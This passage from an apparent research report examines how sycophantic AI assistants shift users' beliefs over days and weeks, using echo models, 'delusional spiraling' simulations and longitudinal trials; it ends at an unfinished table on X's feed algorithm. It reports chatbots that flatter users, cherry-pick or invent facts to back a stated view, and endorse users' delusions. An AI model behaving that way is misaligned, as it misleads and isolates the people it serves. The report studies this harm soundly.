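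If a user would be undecided without the assistant and the shift has a half-life of seven days, fading removes 9.4% of the shift each day. If g is 0.05, the echo puts back 5%, so the net loss is 4.4% a day and the shift levels off at 0.45 standard deviations instead of 0.21. The echo has the same effect as lengthening the half-life from seven days to fifteen.

Once g reaches about 0.094, the echo restores as much as fading removes. The shift then doesn't level off until beliefs reach a limit, such as complete certainty or the end of the rating scale. With g at 0.12, a shift would double about every 27 days even if the fixed slant disappeared.

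This threshold is 1 − r, so it depends on how quickly beliefs fade. It is 0.5 for a half-life of one day but 0.023 for a half-life of thirty days. An echo too weak to sustain a belief that fades quickly could therefore sustain one that fades slowly.

An echo also depends on what the user believed before the first nudge. If g is 0.05 and a user starts half a standard deviation to one side of neutral, the assistant pushes them 0.025 standard deviations further in that direction on the first day. The next table shows the final shifts for two users who start on opposite sides, again with a half-life of seven days.

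| | User starting at +0.5 | User starting at −0.5 | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed slant only (p = 0.02) | +0.21 | +0.21 | +0.21 |
| Echo only (g = 0.05) | +0.56 | −0.56 | 0 |
| Fixed slant and echo | +1.02 | −0.11 | +0.45 |

The fixed slant moves both users in the same direction, while the echo moves them further apart. Under both effects, the second user moves slightly away from the side the slant favours, because the echo of their original view is stronger than the slant.

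Balancing an assistant's replies across all users could remove a fixed slant without reducing the echo. To reduce the echo, a developer would have to make the replies depend less on the view the user has expressed.

A washout can help to separate the two. If a user who began undecided stops using the assistant, the echo stops too, and in this example any existing shift halves in seven days. If the user keeps talking to an assistant that echoes but has no fixed slant, the shift takes fifteen days to halve. The fading after people stop gives an estimate of r alone, and comparing them with people who continue would also give an estimate of g.

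### From a steady echo to two extremes

No belief can grow forever, so a constant g cannot describe the end of the process. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, present a continuous version in which the pull back towards neutral strengthens as the belief becomes more extreme. They track the logarithm of the odds, H, which is zero when the user is 50% sure. For a user with no initial leaning, their equation is

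rate of change of H = aH − 2s × sinh(H)

where a is the strength of the feedback and s is how readily the user switches between the two views without the assistant. The function sinh(H) is almost equal to H near zero but grows much faster further out.

When a is below 2s, the user drifts back to 50% after any disturbance. Above that threshold, 50% is unstable, and even the slightest leaning in either direction grows. The user settles where the growing pull back towards neutral matches the feedback. If s is 0.5 and a is 1.5, the two resting points are 83% and 17% confidence. Raising a to 2 moves them to about 90% and 10%.

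Ghosh and colleagues calculate *a* by multiplying how strongly the assistant echoes the user by how strongly the user responds to flattery. If either is zero, the loop disappears. In their model, strong outside evidence can also move someone from one extreme to the other. But the paper is purely mathematical, and its parameters don't come from measurements of users.

### Signs of a loop in real conversations

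In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar model to real conversations. They collected 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, many of whom came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled whether each message endorsed a delusion, such as the belief that the user had made the chatbot sentient. In the statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with each turn of the conversation.

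Influence can run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, or from either one's earlier messages to their own later ones. When Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to user, the model fitted the data significantly worse. Users strongly influenced the chatbot's next messages, but this effect had a half-life of only 0.46 turns. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker but lasted longer, with a half-life of 0.81 turns. Each party's influence on its own later messages lasted longest, with half-lives of about 2.5 turns.

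Influence with a half-life of less than one turn can still matter. These chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, so a new push often arrived before the last had faded. Over whole conversations, the largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. The simple model's g leaves out this influence because it treats the assistant as responding only to the user's current view. An assistant that sticks to what it said earlier could keep pushing after the user starts to have doubts.

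The data show which messages tended to follow which, not what caused them. Something outside the chat, such as a sleepless night, could have affected a whole run of messages. Mehta and colleagues also studied people whose conversations had already gone badly, so their estimates may not apply to ordinary users. The half-lives are in conversational turns, so we can't use them to estimate how much of a belief survives until the following week.

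### How selected evidence can mislead a rational user

It is tempting to blame such spirals on careless or wishful thinking. Two papers from February 2026 show that a user who reasons perfectly could still fall into one. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a user trying to work out whether, for example, vaccines are safe. In the simulation they are, but the user starts out 50% sure. Each round has four steps:

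1. The user states a view, choosing "safe" or "dangerous" with probabilities that match their current belief.
2. The chatbot draws two facts from the world. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. In an impartial reply, it picks one of the two at random. In a sycophantic reply, it reports something that supports the view the user has just stated, even if it has to make it up.
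4. The user updates their belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the reply was impartial.

Each reply multiplies the odds of one view by 1.5, so a user who hears 12 more replies for one side than for the other goes from 50% to more than 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users ever became 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous. This hardly ever happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened to half the users when all replies were.

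An impartial chatbot supports the false view in 40% of its replies, so the user comes to believe the truth in the long run. If the user keeps stating the false view, sycophantic replies raise that share, and it passes 50% once more than one reply in six is sycophantic. Above that rate, the average reply moves the user further from the truth. The rate plays the same role as the threshold for g, though some unlucky users will come to believe the false view even below it.

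Making the chatbot truthful reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the model, a truthful chatbot can only choose between the two facts it has drawn. At least one of them points away from the truth 64% of the time, so a fully sycophantic chatbot can support the false view in 64% of its replies without lying. In the simulations, truthful chatbots misled fewer users than chatbots that invented facts, but the risk still rose significantly when 10% of replies were sycophantic.

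Chandra and colleagues then modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to infer how often from its replies. Far fewer of these users were misled. When the chatbot invented facts, the risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot if between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the risk fell because the user noticed the pattern. Sycophancy was harder to detect when the chatbot only selected which truths to tell, and the risk then stayed significantly raised at every rate from 20% upwards.

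Batista and Griffiths analyse a purer case, in which the chatbot draws every example from the user's own hypothesis. Their result, that individual users grow more certain while the average belief does not change, follows from rational updating. Rational people cannot expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction, because they would already have moved. Normally, evidence from the world can differ from what they expect, and those differences move them towards the truth. Here the examples come from the users' own beliefs, so on average they appear exactly as often as the users expect.

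In the number-rule experiment that accompanies the proof, contradicting users helped them less than showing them impartial evidence. When the chatbot deliberately chose sequences that contradicted people's guesses, 14.1% of them found the rule, less than half the share who found it with random sequences.

Neither model includes fading. A piece of evidence counts as much after 100 rounds as when it arrived, which is reasonable for an evening's conversation but less so for several months. Suppose a user receives one reply a day, every reply supports the false view, and each reply's effect on the log odds halves every seven days. The user's confidence would level off at 98.7%, just short of the 99% that Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophe. If the effect halved every day, confidence would level off at 69%.

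Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can be expected to resist a sycophantic chatbot. But people who forget what the chatbot told them, or never paid it much attention, might resist it better than a reasoner who remembers and weighs every reply.

### Advice that brought people closer together

If users take an assistant's agreement at face value, those who begin on opposite sides should move further apart. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with about 1,500 US adults and 30 decisions of the kind economists study, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, and whether to support a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation.

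Each participant faced ten of the decisions and began each one by saying which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chose straight away, and for others they first chatted for about three minutes, either with an ordinary assistant or with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann assigned these conditions at random.

The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's leaning. Yet on average it moved people away from their initial leanings, narrowing the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. When the researchers described the experiment to 249 experts, 82% predicted that the gap would widen.

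With the more sycophantic assistant, 77% of considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the gap narrowed by only 0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Adding sycophancy therefore pushed people apart, as the theories predict, but only enough to cancel whatever had been bringing them together.

In terms of the simple model, the ordinary assistant behaved as if g were negative, although most of what it said supported the user. Counting sycophantic replies would have given the wrong sign, so researchers have to measure what happens to users to estimate g.

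Conlon and Schwardmann think the assistant brought people's beliefs closer together mainly by giving them information. On questions with a correct answer, people who chatted with it made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Beliefs also converged more in conversations where the assistant stated more facts, though this is only a correlation.

They also suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. Someone who expects seven supporting arguments out of ten and hears only six may reasonably take this as a hint of doubt. In their theoretical model, only unexpected sycophancy distorts decisions. This fits their finding that the gap narrowed more among people who use AI at least weekly. Chandra and colleagues' warned user, by contrast, has to learn the chatbot's habits from scratch, and sometimes becomes convinced of the false view first.

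Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. Each model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, but about three quarters were less one-sided than the ordinary assistant in the experiment.

The experiment provides less evidence about rare spirals. A three-minute chat cannot reproduce 100 rounds of agreement, and if one user in a thousand spiralled, the average would hardly change. A narrower gap also does not prove that the influence was harmless. The gap would also narrow if an assistant drew everyone towards the answer it favours, and a question such as how much to give a stranger has no correct answer to justify that.

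The choice of decisions matters too. Few people's sense of identity depends much on their investment portfolio, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on subjects such as politics or personal conflict. But they point out that some of the evidence of harm comes from comparing a sycophantic assistant with one designed to be the opposite. Cheng and colleagues' study of real conflicts made this comparison, which can't show whether people would have been better off with no assistant.

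### From one session to several months

One session can show that a particular assistant does not inevitably push people towards extremes, and it gives an estimate of p. But it doesn't measure the half-life, and depending on the half-life, a push of 0.02 standard deviations could lead to a final shift of 0.04, 0.21 or 0.88.

The echo might also change over time. The facts that brought Conlon and Schwardmann's participants together would be new only once. By the tenth conversation about the same quarrel, an assistant may have little new to tell the user but could still agree with them, so g could start negative and become positive. Alternatively, users might learn to discount the agreement, and g would fall. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend over the ten decisions, but each was on a different subject, so this didn't test repeated advice on the same one.

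Longer studies have begun to provide the missing measurements. Ibrahim and colleagues tracked people over three weeks of use, and researchers could use the session-by-session persuasion scores in *Talk2AI* to jointly estimate how large each push is and how quickly its effect fades.

Without such data, an evaluator can still calculate a worst case from a single session, but the result is very sensitive to the echo. Suppose an experiment shows that one day's use shifts beliefs by no more than 0.005 standard deviations, and nobody thinks the half-life is longer than thirty days. With no echo (g = 0), the total shift cannot exceed 0.22 standard deviations. If g is only 0.02, the limit rises to 1.8 standard deviations.

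An echo that weak would be almost impossible to detect in a day. It would widen the gap between people who start one standard deviation above neutral and those who start one below by 0.04 standard deviations. If Velez and colleagues had split their 2,566 participants by starting side, their margin of error for such a change would have been about 0.07 standard deviations. With a thirty-day half-life, however, six weeks of daily use would widen the gap by about 1.6 standard deviations, which a trial with a few hundred people could detect.

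## Running a randomised trial over several weeks

Researchers can test the overall effect of AI use on beliefs without identifying every nudge. They randomly assign people to different assistants, or to no assistant, and compare the groups' beliefs several weeks later. The difference includes any fading, echo or resistance during that time, so researchers don't have to model them separately.

### What each comparison shows

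Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study had four arms, or groups: a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI and no AI. The three assistants ran on the same model, GPT-4o, with the same instructions about tone and format. A single set of instructions was enough to make the model sycophantic. Language models tend to affirm users even when nobody asks them to, so the neutral version needed a second pass to remove any validating language from the model's draft reply. The challenging version added a hidden exchange in which the "user" asked the model to point out flaws in their reasoning.

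People with the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging AI, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral AI. The comparison with the neutral AI isolates the effect of affirmation, while the comparison with the challenging AI also includes the effect of not being challenged. Without the neutral arm, researchers might have concluded that sycophancy makes people more certain, when challenge may have made them less certain.

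Only a no-AI arm can show whether people would have been better off without the assistant. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants became slightly less lonely but socialised less. Participants in every arm used the chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

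Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty in *Tailored to you*. They gave 992 people daily relationship advice for five days from one of three chatbots, two of which were personalised. In all three arms, people felt closer to the chatbot after each session and rated it as more competent. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to repeated exposure. Growing used to the daily questionnaire might also have contributed, but the trial couldn't test this because no group answered the questionnaire without chatting.

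With a no-AI arm, a difference between the arms could come from how much participants thought about the topic rather than from the AI. Ibrahim and colleagues' no-AI participants only filled in a survey at the start and another at the end, while the others spent 12 sessions thinking about their own dilemmas. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gave its comparison group word games, which provide a daily routine but no reason to reflect. Writing a private diary about the quarrel might be a better match for a trial about family quarrels.

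Researchers can't stop people in a no-AI arm from using AI on their own. Akbulut and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using it daily. If many participants in the no-AI arm use AI anyway, the trial will underestimate its effect. Researchers should at least ask participants about their outside AI use, as Akbulut and colleagues did. Their results held up when they adjusted for the answers.

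Researchers need a comparison group with a single exposure to find out what repetition adds. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, self-disclosing and apparently invested in the user (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). In one trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to the model every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people from the same pool had one conversation and took a final survey a month later.

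The daily trial shows that a first session can be misleading. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. The difference in reliance on the AI between people who discussed emotional topics and those who discussed politics grew instead. The emotional-topics group relied on it 7 points more in week one and 10 points more in week four.

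Arms can also differ in ways that researchers didn't intend. One of Akbulut and colleagues' chatbots remembered earlier conversations, and its users were less inclined to take its advice than users of the unpersonalised chatbot (*d* = −0.35). But this difference was already present after the first session, when the chatbot had no earlier conversations to remember. Its instructions on how to personalise replies may have changed its behaviour from the start. The researchers could see the early difference because they measured after every session. If they had only surveyed users on day five, they might have attributed it to the memory.

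### How many people, and for how long

The number of people a trial needs depends mainly on the size of the effect. For two arms of equal size, the standard formula is

people per arm = 15.7/d²

A trial with 80% power has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true difference is *d* standard deviations. At the 5% significance level, this requires *d* to be about 2.8 standard errors. With *n* people per arm, the standard error of the difference is √(2/*n*) standard deviations, so each arm needs about 2 × 2.8²/*d*², or 15.7/*d*², people.

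The next table applies the formula to the running example of one nudge of 0.02 standard deviations a day, assuming that shifts have a seven-day half-life. The last column shows the number needed if researchers also measure the belief at the start and those answers correlate at 0.7 with the final ones.

| What the trial measures | Expected shift (d) | People per arm | With a baseline measure |
|---|---|---|---|
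| A single nudge | 0.02 | 39,000 | 20,000 |
| One week of daily nudges | 0.11 | 1,400 | 710 |
| Three weeks | 0.19 | 455 | 230 |
| Six weeks | 0.21 | 360 | 180 |
| Two weeks after nudges stop, once the shift has levelled off | 0.05 | 5,600 | 2,800 |

A three-week trial needs fewer conversations, as well as fewer people, than a trial of a single nudge. If each arm has 455 people who chat once a day, it produces about 9,600 conversations, a quarter of the 39,000 needed to detect the effect of a single nudge.

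With the shorter half-life, extending the trial from three weeks to six reduces the number of participants needed by only about a fifth, because the shift has nearly levelled off by three weeks. With a half-life of thirty days, the expected shift would grow from 0.34 to 0.54, and the number needed per arm would fall from about 140 to 53. The longer trial would also better distinguish the two half-lives, since the predicted shifts differ by 0.15 at three weeks and by 0.33 at six.

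A baseline measure helps because people's opinions differ widely before the trial begins. Someone who strongly supports a policy in June will probably still support it in September, and adjusting for the June answer removes that part of the variation. The adjustment multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two answers, so a correlation of 0.7 gives a factor of 0.51. Asking three times before the trial and averaging the answers would reduce the three-week requirement further, from 230 to about 175, if every pair of answers correlates at 0.7.

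Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of opinion on basic income, along with other characteristics. Their standard error was 0.018 standard deviations, compared with about 0.04 for an unadjusted comparison of the same 2,566 respondents. Without adjustment, halving the standard error would take four times as many respondents.

These calculations assume that everyone receives the nudges. Velez and colleagues expected nearly all treated participants to hear about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story and suggested conversation topics to the platform in every arm, and the share reached 60% by the end. If nudges reach only 60% of an arm, the average effect shrinks to 60% of its full size and the required sample rises by a factor of 1/0.6², or 2.8. The three-week trial would then need about 1,260 people per arm instead of 455. Researchers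 can detect this problem inexpensively by running a pilot and counting the nudges that appear on participants' screens.

Asking about the belief several times during the trial helps show whether the effect is growing, steady or shrinking. But it can also reveal what the study is about, and people may repeat last week's answer to appear consistent. Velez and colleagues asked one question about basic income each week, among questions about other policies, and kept the full three-question scale for the end.

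Giving everyone both assistants in turn would require fewer participants. Conlon and Schwardmann did this within a single session, using a different decision each time, but over several weeks the effects of the first assistant would carry over into the period with the second. If those effects had a half-life of seven days, a quarter of the initial shift would remain after a two-week break.

### Measuring what remains

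Measuring again after a washout shows how much of a shift remains, but a small remaining shift is hard to detect. The remaining shift of 0.05 in the table's last row is about a quarter of what the three-week trial measures, so detecting it takes 12 times as many people. A trial with 455 people per arm has a margin of error of 0.13 without a baseline adjustment, so if its follow-up finds no significant difference, the shift may have disappeared or a quarter of it may remain.

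Velez and colleagues' side test on social media had an unusually long series of follow-ups. The effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations in three weeks, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 from the fifth week to the eighth, and was 0.03 by the ninth. More than 2,300 people answered each survey, but each figure still has a margin of error of about 0.08. The results fit a fast decline followed by a slow one, but they could equally come from a steady decline.

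The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the main trial ended. They cancelled it because the first effect was so small. That saved money, but it means the trial can't show whether any of the effect lasted.

### Drop-out

The longer a trial runs, the more people leave it, and they don't leave at random. Someone who wants reassurance may quit if assigned a challenging assistant, while a sceptic may quit if assigned a flattering one. The people who remain in one arm then differ from those in the other, even if the assistants have changed nobody's mind.

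Equal drop-out rates make bias less likely but don't rule it out, because each arm could lose a different kind of person. Velez and colleagues got final answers from 81% of people in every arm. They also used 20 characteristics measured beforehand, such as age, politics and trust in the platform, to check whether the kinds of people who gave final answers differed between arms, and found no sign that they did.

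In one experiment in *Just the Facts*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), dropout differed between groups. About 5% of people who discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it left before the end, compared with 2.4% of those who chatted about an unrelated subject. The researchers counted everyone who left as having unchanged beliefs, and the estimated effect was still 12.5 points out of 100.

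An argument with a chatbot might have hardened some people's beliefs, so that assumption isn't the worst case. But only 18 people left the debunking arm. Even if all of them had become completely certain of their theory, the arm's average fall in belief would have been about 13 points instead of 14.6. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* took a similar approach to its follow-up after five to ten months, and the AI's advantage over human persuaders remained both after reweighting and under bounds on the possible effect of drop-out.

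Such calculations are convincing only when few people leave the trial. Researchers should therefore keep surveying people who have stopped using the assistant, and compare the arms using everyone assigned to them, however much they used the assistant.

### Hiding the purpose

People who guess what a trial is about may give the answers they think the researchers want, or stick to their earlier answers to prove that nobody can influence them. This biases the result most when people in one arm are more likely to guess than people in another. That difference is hard to avoid in a trial with a no-AI arm, because people in that arm know they have no assistant.

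In another of their experiments, Costello and colleagues told 132 people beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 among people who received no such warning. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the effect. The experiment also tested factual arguments in a single session. A warning about weeks of flattery might matter more, since people who know that praise is automatic have a reason to discount it.

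Researchers can conceal a trial's specific purpose without deceiving people about the general risk. Velez and colleagues told everyone that they might encounter persuasive information. Even so, after eight weeks, people whose assistant argued about basic income rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" than the control group rated theirs. Researchers should ask participants in every arm about any suspicions, after the main questions so that asking doesn't influence those answers. Akbulut and colleagues told participants at the end which version they had used and let them withdraw their data. That seems a reasonable minimum for a trial that may change how people see their relationships.

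### Three weeks of sycophantic advice

Ibrahim and colleagues' trial is the most direct test so far of sustained sycophancy. They recruited 1,400 US adults, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364. People in the three AI arms had four conversations a week for three weeks. They chose one of 16 personal topics for each conversation, which lasted 7 to 20 turns. The assistants had no memory of earlier sessions.

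The topics involved actions that may be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help somebody or neglecting sleep. Ibrahim and colleagues chose them because uncritical agreement about them could do real harm. The results may therefore overstate the effect of sycophancy on someone who mostly asks about recipes and spreadsheets.

The researchers named four primary outcomes in advance as the main tests: preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers, feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above others. The table compares the sycophantic arm with the neutral one.

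| Outcome | Effect of sycophancy (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close others over AI as advisers | −0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 | No |
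| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No |

The preference for close others was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic arm. This was the only primary outcome that showed a clear effect. Ibrahim and colleagues also preregistered social satisfaction, but as an exploratory measure, so that result needs replication more than the first.

If the arms were equal, each had about 341 people. Solving the formula for effect size gives √(15.7/341), or 0.21, as the smallest effect the trial had an 80% chance of detecting without a baseline adjustment. The two significant effects, 0.19 and 0.20, are just below this. When a trial has only a moderate chance of detecting an effect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large, so the true effects may well be smaller.

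The null results also don't rule out small effects. Without a baseline adjustment, a comparison of this size has a margin of error of about 0.15 standard deviations. Adjustment would narrow that, but intellectual humility could still have changed slightly in either direction. Suppose each of the 12 conversations had moved humility by 0.02 standard deviations, with a half-life of seven days. The total after three weeks would be 0.11, and the trial would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

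The smaller preference for close others appeared early and then held steady, but this probably doesn't rule out accumulation. With a seven-day half-life, an effect of 0.19 after three weeks would already have been about 0.11 after one week, and the weekly surveys were probably not precise enough to distinguish that growth from a constant effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that satisfaction fell because the AI came close to making users feel as understood as the people in their lives did. Participants in the neutral arm felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the AI. In the sycophantic arm, the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. However, the trial randomised only the assistant, so other factors could explain the link between the gap and satisfaction. For example, a user whose friendships were going badly for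 other reasons might feel both less understood and less satisfied.

Drop-out was higher than in the one-session experiments. In the AI arms, 15.7% of people didn't complete all 12 sessions, and 10% of the no-AI arm didn't complete both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in drop-out between conditions. However, their test statistic and p-value fit a comparison of three groups, so the test seems to cover only the AI arms.

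The effect on advice preferences would have disappeared entirely only if the people who left had shown an effect of about one standard deviation in the opposite direction. That is unlikely, but a much smaller difference could have made the result statistically insignificant. The analysis included the answers of people who left partway through, on the assumption that their earlier answers account for any difference between them and those who stayed.

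All these results measure the effect of adding affirmation to AI advice, so they don't show whether neutral AI advice made people more or less satisfied than they would have been without it.

### Stable convictions after four weekly debates

*Talk2AI*, the dataset of persuasive conversations, seems to point the other way. Over four weeks, 770 Italian adults had one ten-turn conversation a week about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. Each person discussed the same topic with the same language model, one of four, throughout. After each conversation, they rated from 1 to 100 how strongly they still held their initial arguments and how far the conversation had changed their views.

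*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) found that most conviction ratings changed little from one week to the next, and that people who started out highly convinced rarely became much less so. Participants did report some change of opinion, especially if they trusted language models. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that repeated AI arguments affect people's sense of having been influenced more than their convictions.

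Random assignment allows a fair comparison between the four models, but the trial can't show that the conversations had no effect on conviction, because participants in all four arms talked to an AI. Suppose a month of news about heatwaves would have raised the average conviction about climate change from 70 to 76, but the assistant's objections held it at 70. The average rating wouldn't change, even though the assistant had an effect of six points.

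The trial also has no baseline rating of conviction, because participants gave their first rating after the first conversation. If each further conversation adds less than the last, as with repeated trivia statements, much of the change may have happened before that rating.

Carrillo and colleagues also show stability by sorting the ratings into five bands and counting moves between them. Somebody who went from 65 to 85 over the four weeks would have stayed in the same band. They used the bands only to display the data, and their statistical models use the full scale, but the impression that people stayed close to where they started comes largely from the bands.

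Dropout could also have biased the sample. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 finished all four conversations and 770 passed the quality checks. The other 1,830 averaged about one session each. Suppose one in five registrants was easily shaken by the AI's arguments, and that 15% of these people finished, compared with 33% of everyone else. Only about one in ten finishers would then be easily shaken, and convictions would look more stable than they were. The bias could also run the other way if stubborn people found the exercise pointless and left, and nobody can tell from the finishers alone which of these happened, if either did.

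The conversations were also unlike ordinary use. The model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the user's opening argument and, later, never to let the user change the subject. The website suggested that users ask whether the model was sure, or explain why it was wrong. This resembles Ibrahim and colleagues' challenging arm more than their sycophantic one, and people who have to defend a position may hold on to it more firmly. The two trials therefore don't contradict each other. Ibrahim and colleagues found that affirmation shifted how people felt about their advisers and friends, while this trial found little change among people who completed a month of debates.

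The link between trust and opinion change is also hard to interpret. People who trust language models may be easier to persuade, or they may be more willing to say that a conversation changed them. A group that discussed an unrelated topic with the same models would have helped to separate these explanations, if researchers had asked everyone about the same beliefs before and after the conversations.

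### Testing whether two kinds of nudge interact

A *factorial* trial assigns each kind of nudge separately, so it can show whether one-sided answers and unearned agreement reinforce each other, which a trial with one sycophantic arm can't. In the simplest version, one group receives only one-sided answers, one only unearned agreement, one both, and one neither. Every participant contributes to the estimate of each kind's average effect, so studying two kinds takes no more people than studying one.

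The interaction is the effect of adding agreement for people who already receive one-sided answers, minus its effect for people who don't. If the effects sum, the interaction is zero. Estimating the interaction takes many more people than estimating an average effect, because it is the difference between two differences, each with its own error. In the running example, a trial could detect an average effect of 0.19 with about 900 people in total. Detecting an interaction of the same size would take four times as many people, and detecting an interaction half that size would take 16 times as many, or about 14,600. A baseline correlation of 0.7 would reduce this to about 7,400.

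Several of the existing trials were factorial. Fang and colleagues crossed three modes of talking to ChatGPT (text, neutral voice and engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation, which left about 109 people in each of the nine groups. Without a baseline adjustment, the trial could reliably detect an interaction between any two modes and two kinds of conversation only if it was at least about 0.54 standard deviations. Fang and colleagues reported that the effects of voice and topic varied with the time people spent chatting, but they didn't randomise that time.

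Kirk and colleagues crossed five intensities of relationship-seeking with two kinds of topic and with whether the model could see earlier conversations. Using five intensities allowed them to estimate a dose-response curve. Attachment and enjoyment peaked at moderate intensity, so a trial that compared only the most relationship-seeking version with the default could have missed the peak.

Researchers can also test whether an effect depends on something they don't assign. Before a four-week trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked participants whether they would talk about personal issues with an AI, a person or both. Researchers can then estimate the effect of assigned use separately for people who would have chosen AI and people who would not. The two groups may differ in other ways, though, so a difference between their results doesn't prove that the choice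 itself matters.

Even a precisely measured interaction is easy to misread, because it can come entirely from the shape of the dose-response curve. This is why two bottles of one chemical appear to reinforce each other in the sham combination. Suppose two kinds of nudge are interchangeable, and each is present at half the dose that gives a 50% effect. If the response starts slowly, as in the earlier curve x²/(1+x²), each alone has a 20% effect and both together have a 50% effect, which would be measured in a standard test as an interaction of +10 percentage points. With the flattening curve x/(1+x), each alone has a 33% effect and both together again have a 50% effect, so the measured interaction would be −17 points.

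To test dose addition instead, researchers can compare a mixture with equivalent doses of its parts. Suppose earlier experiments show that 20 unearned agreements a week shift a belief as far as ten one-sided answers. One arm would receive 20 agreements a week, another would receive ten one-sided answers, and a third would receive half of each, ten agreements and five answers. Under dose addition, all three arms should show the same shift, whatever the shape of the dose-response curve. If the mixture has a larger effect than either kind alone, the two kinds reinforce each other. If beliefs in the single-kind arms shift by 0.19, detecting a mixture effect 50% larger would take about 1,800 people per arm, or about 930 with a baseline measure.

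## Experimenting on deployed recommendation feeds

In most of the longer trials, people used an assistant that researchers had set up for the study. Researchers can also run randomised experiments on products that people already use, and the largest of these have been on social media feeds.

### Switching a feed on or off

A platform can use account ID numbers to randomly assign accounts to different versions of its feed on its own servers. Outside researchers have to pay users to choose a particular setting, or ask them to install a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear on the screen. Users who choose a setting know which feed they have. An extension can hide this, but it doesn't work in phone apps.

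Researchers also have to choose between an *addition test*, which gives the algorithm to people who haven't been using it, and a *removal test*, which takes it away from people who have. The two tests would have equal and opposite results if a feed influenced people only while they used it, but if the influence lasts, a removal test may find nothing. Similarly, researchers who persuaded half of a group of lifelong smokers to quit for seven weeks would find little difference in lung cancer rates between the two halves.

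### Seven weeks on X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran both tests at once. In 2023, users of X could choose between a chronological feed, with posts from the accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added some from other accounts. Of the 4,965 active US users in the study, 76% started on the algorithmic feed, the default. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it for about seven weeks and answer a final survey. About 85% said they complied always or most of the time.

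Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm became more conservative on several issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

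The researchers detected no change in which party people identified with or in their hostility towards the other party. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that the team had not expected the effects to be so one-directional.

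The removal test had about 3,760 participants, three times as many as the addition test, so a small sample doesn't explain why it found no clear effect. The estimated change in the combined index was +0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.04, which rules out a fall of 0.12. The difference between the two tests is less certain for single questions, and on the Trump investigations alone it could be due to chance.

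### How a removal test can return zero

The table shows the share of people in each group who called the Trump investigations unacceptable at the end of the experiment.

| | Assigned to chronological feed | Assigned to algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
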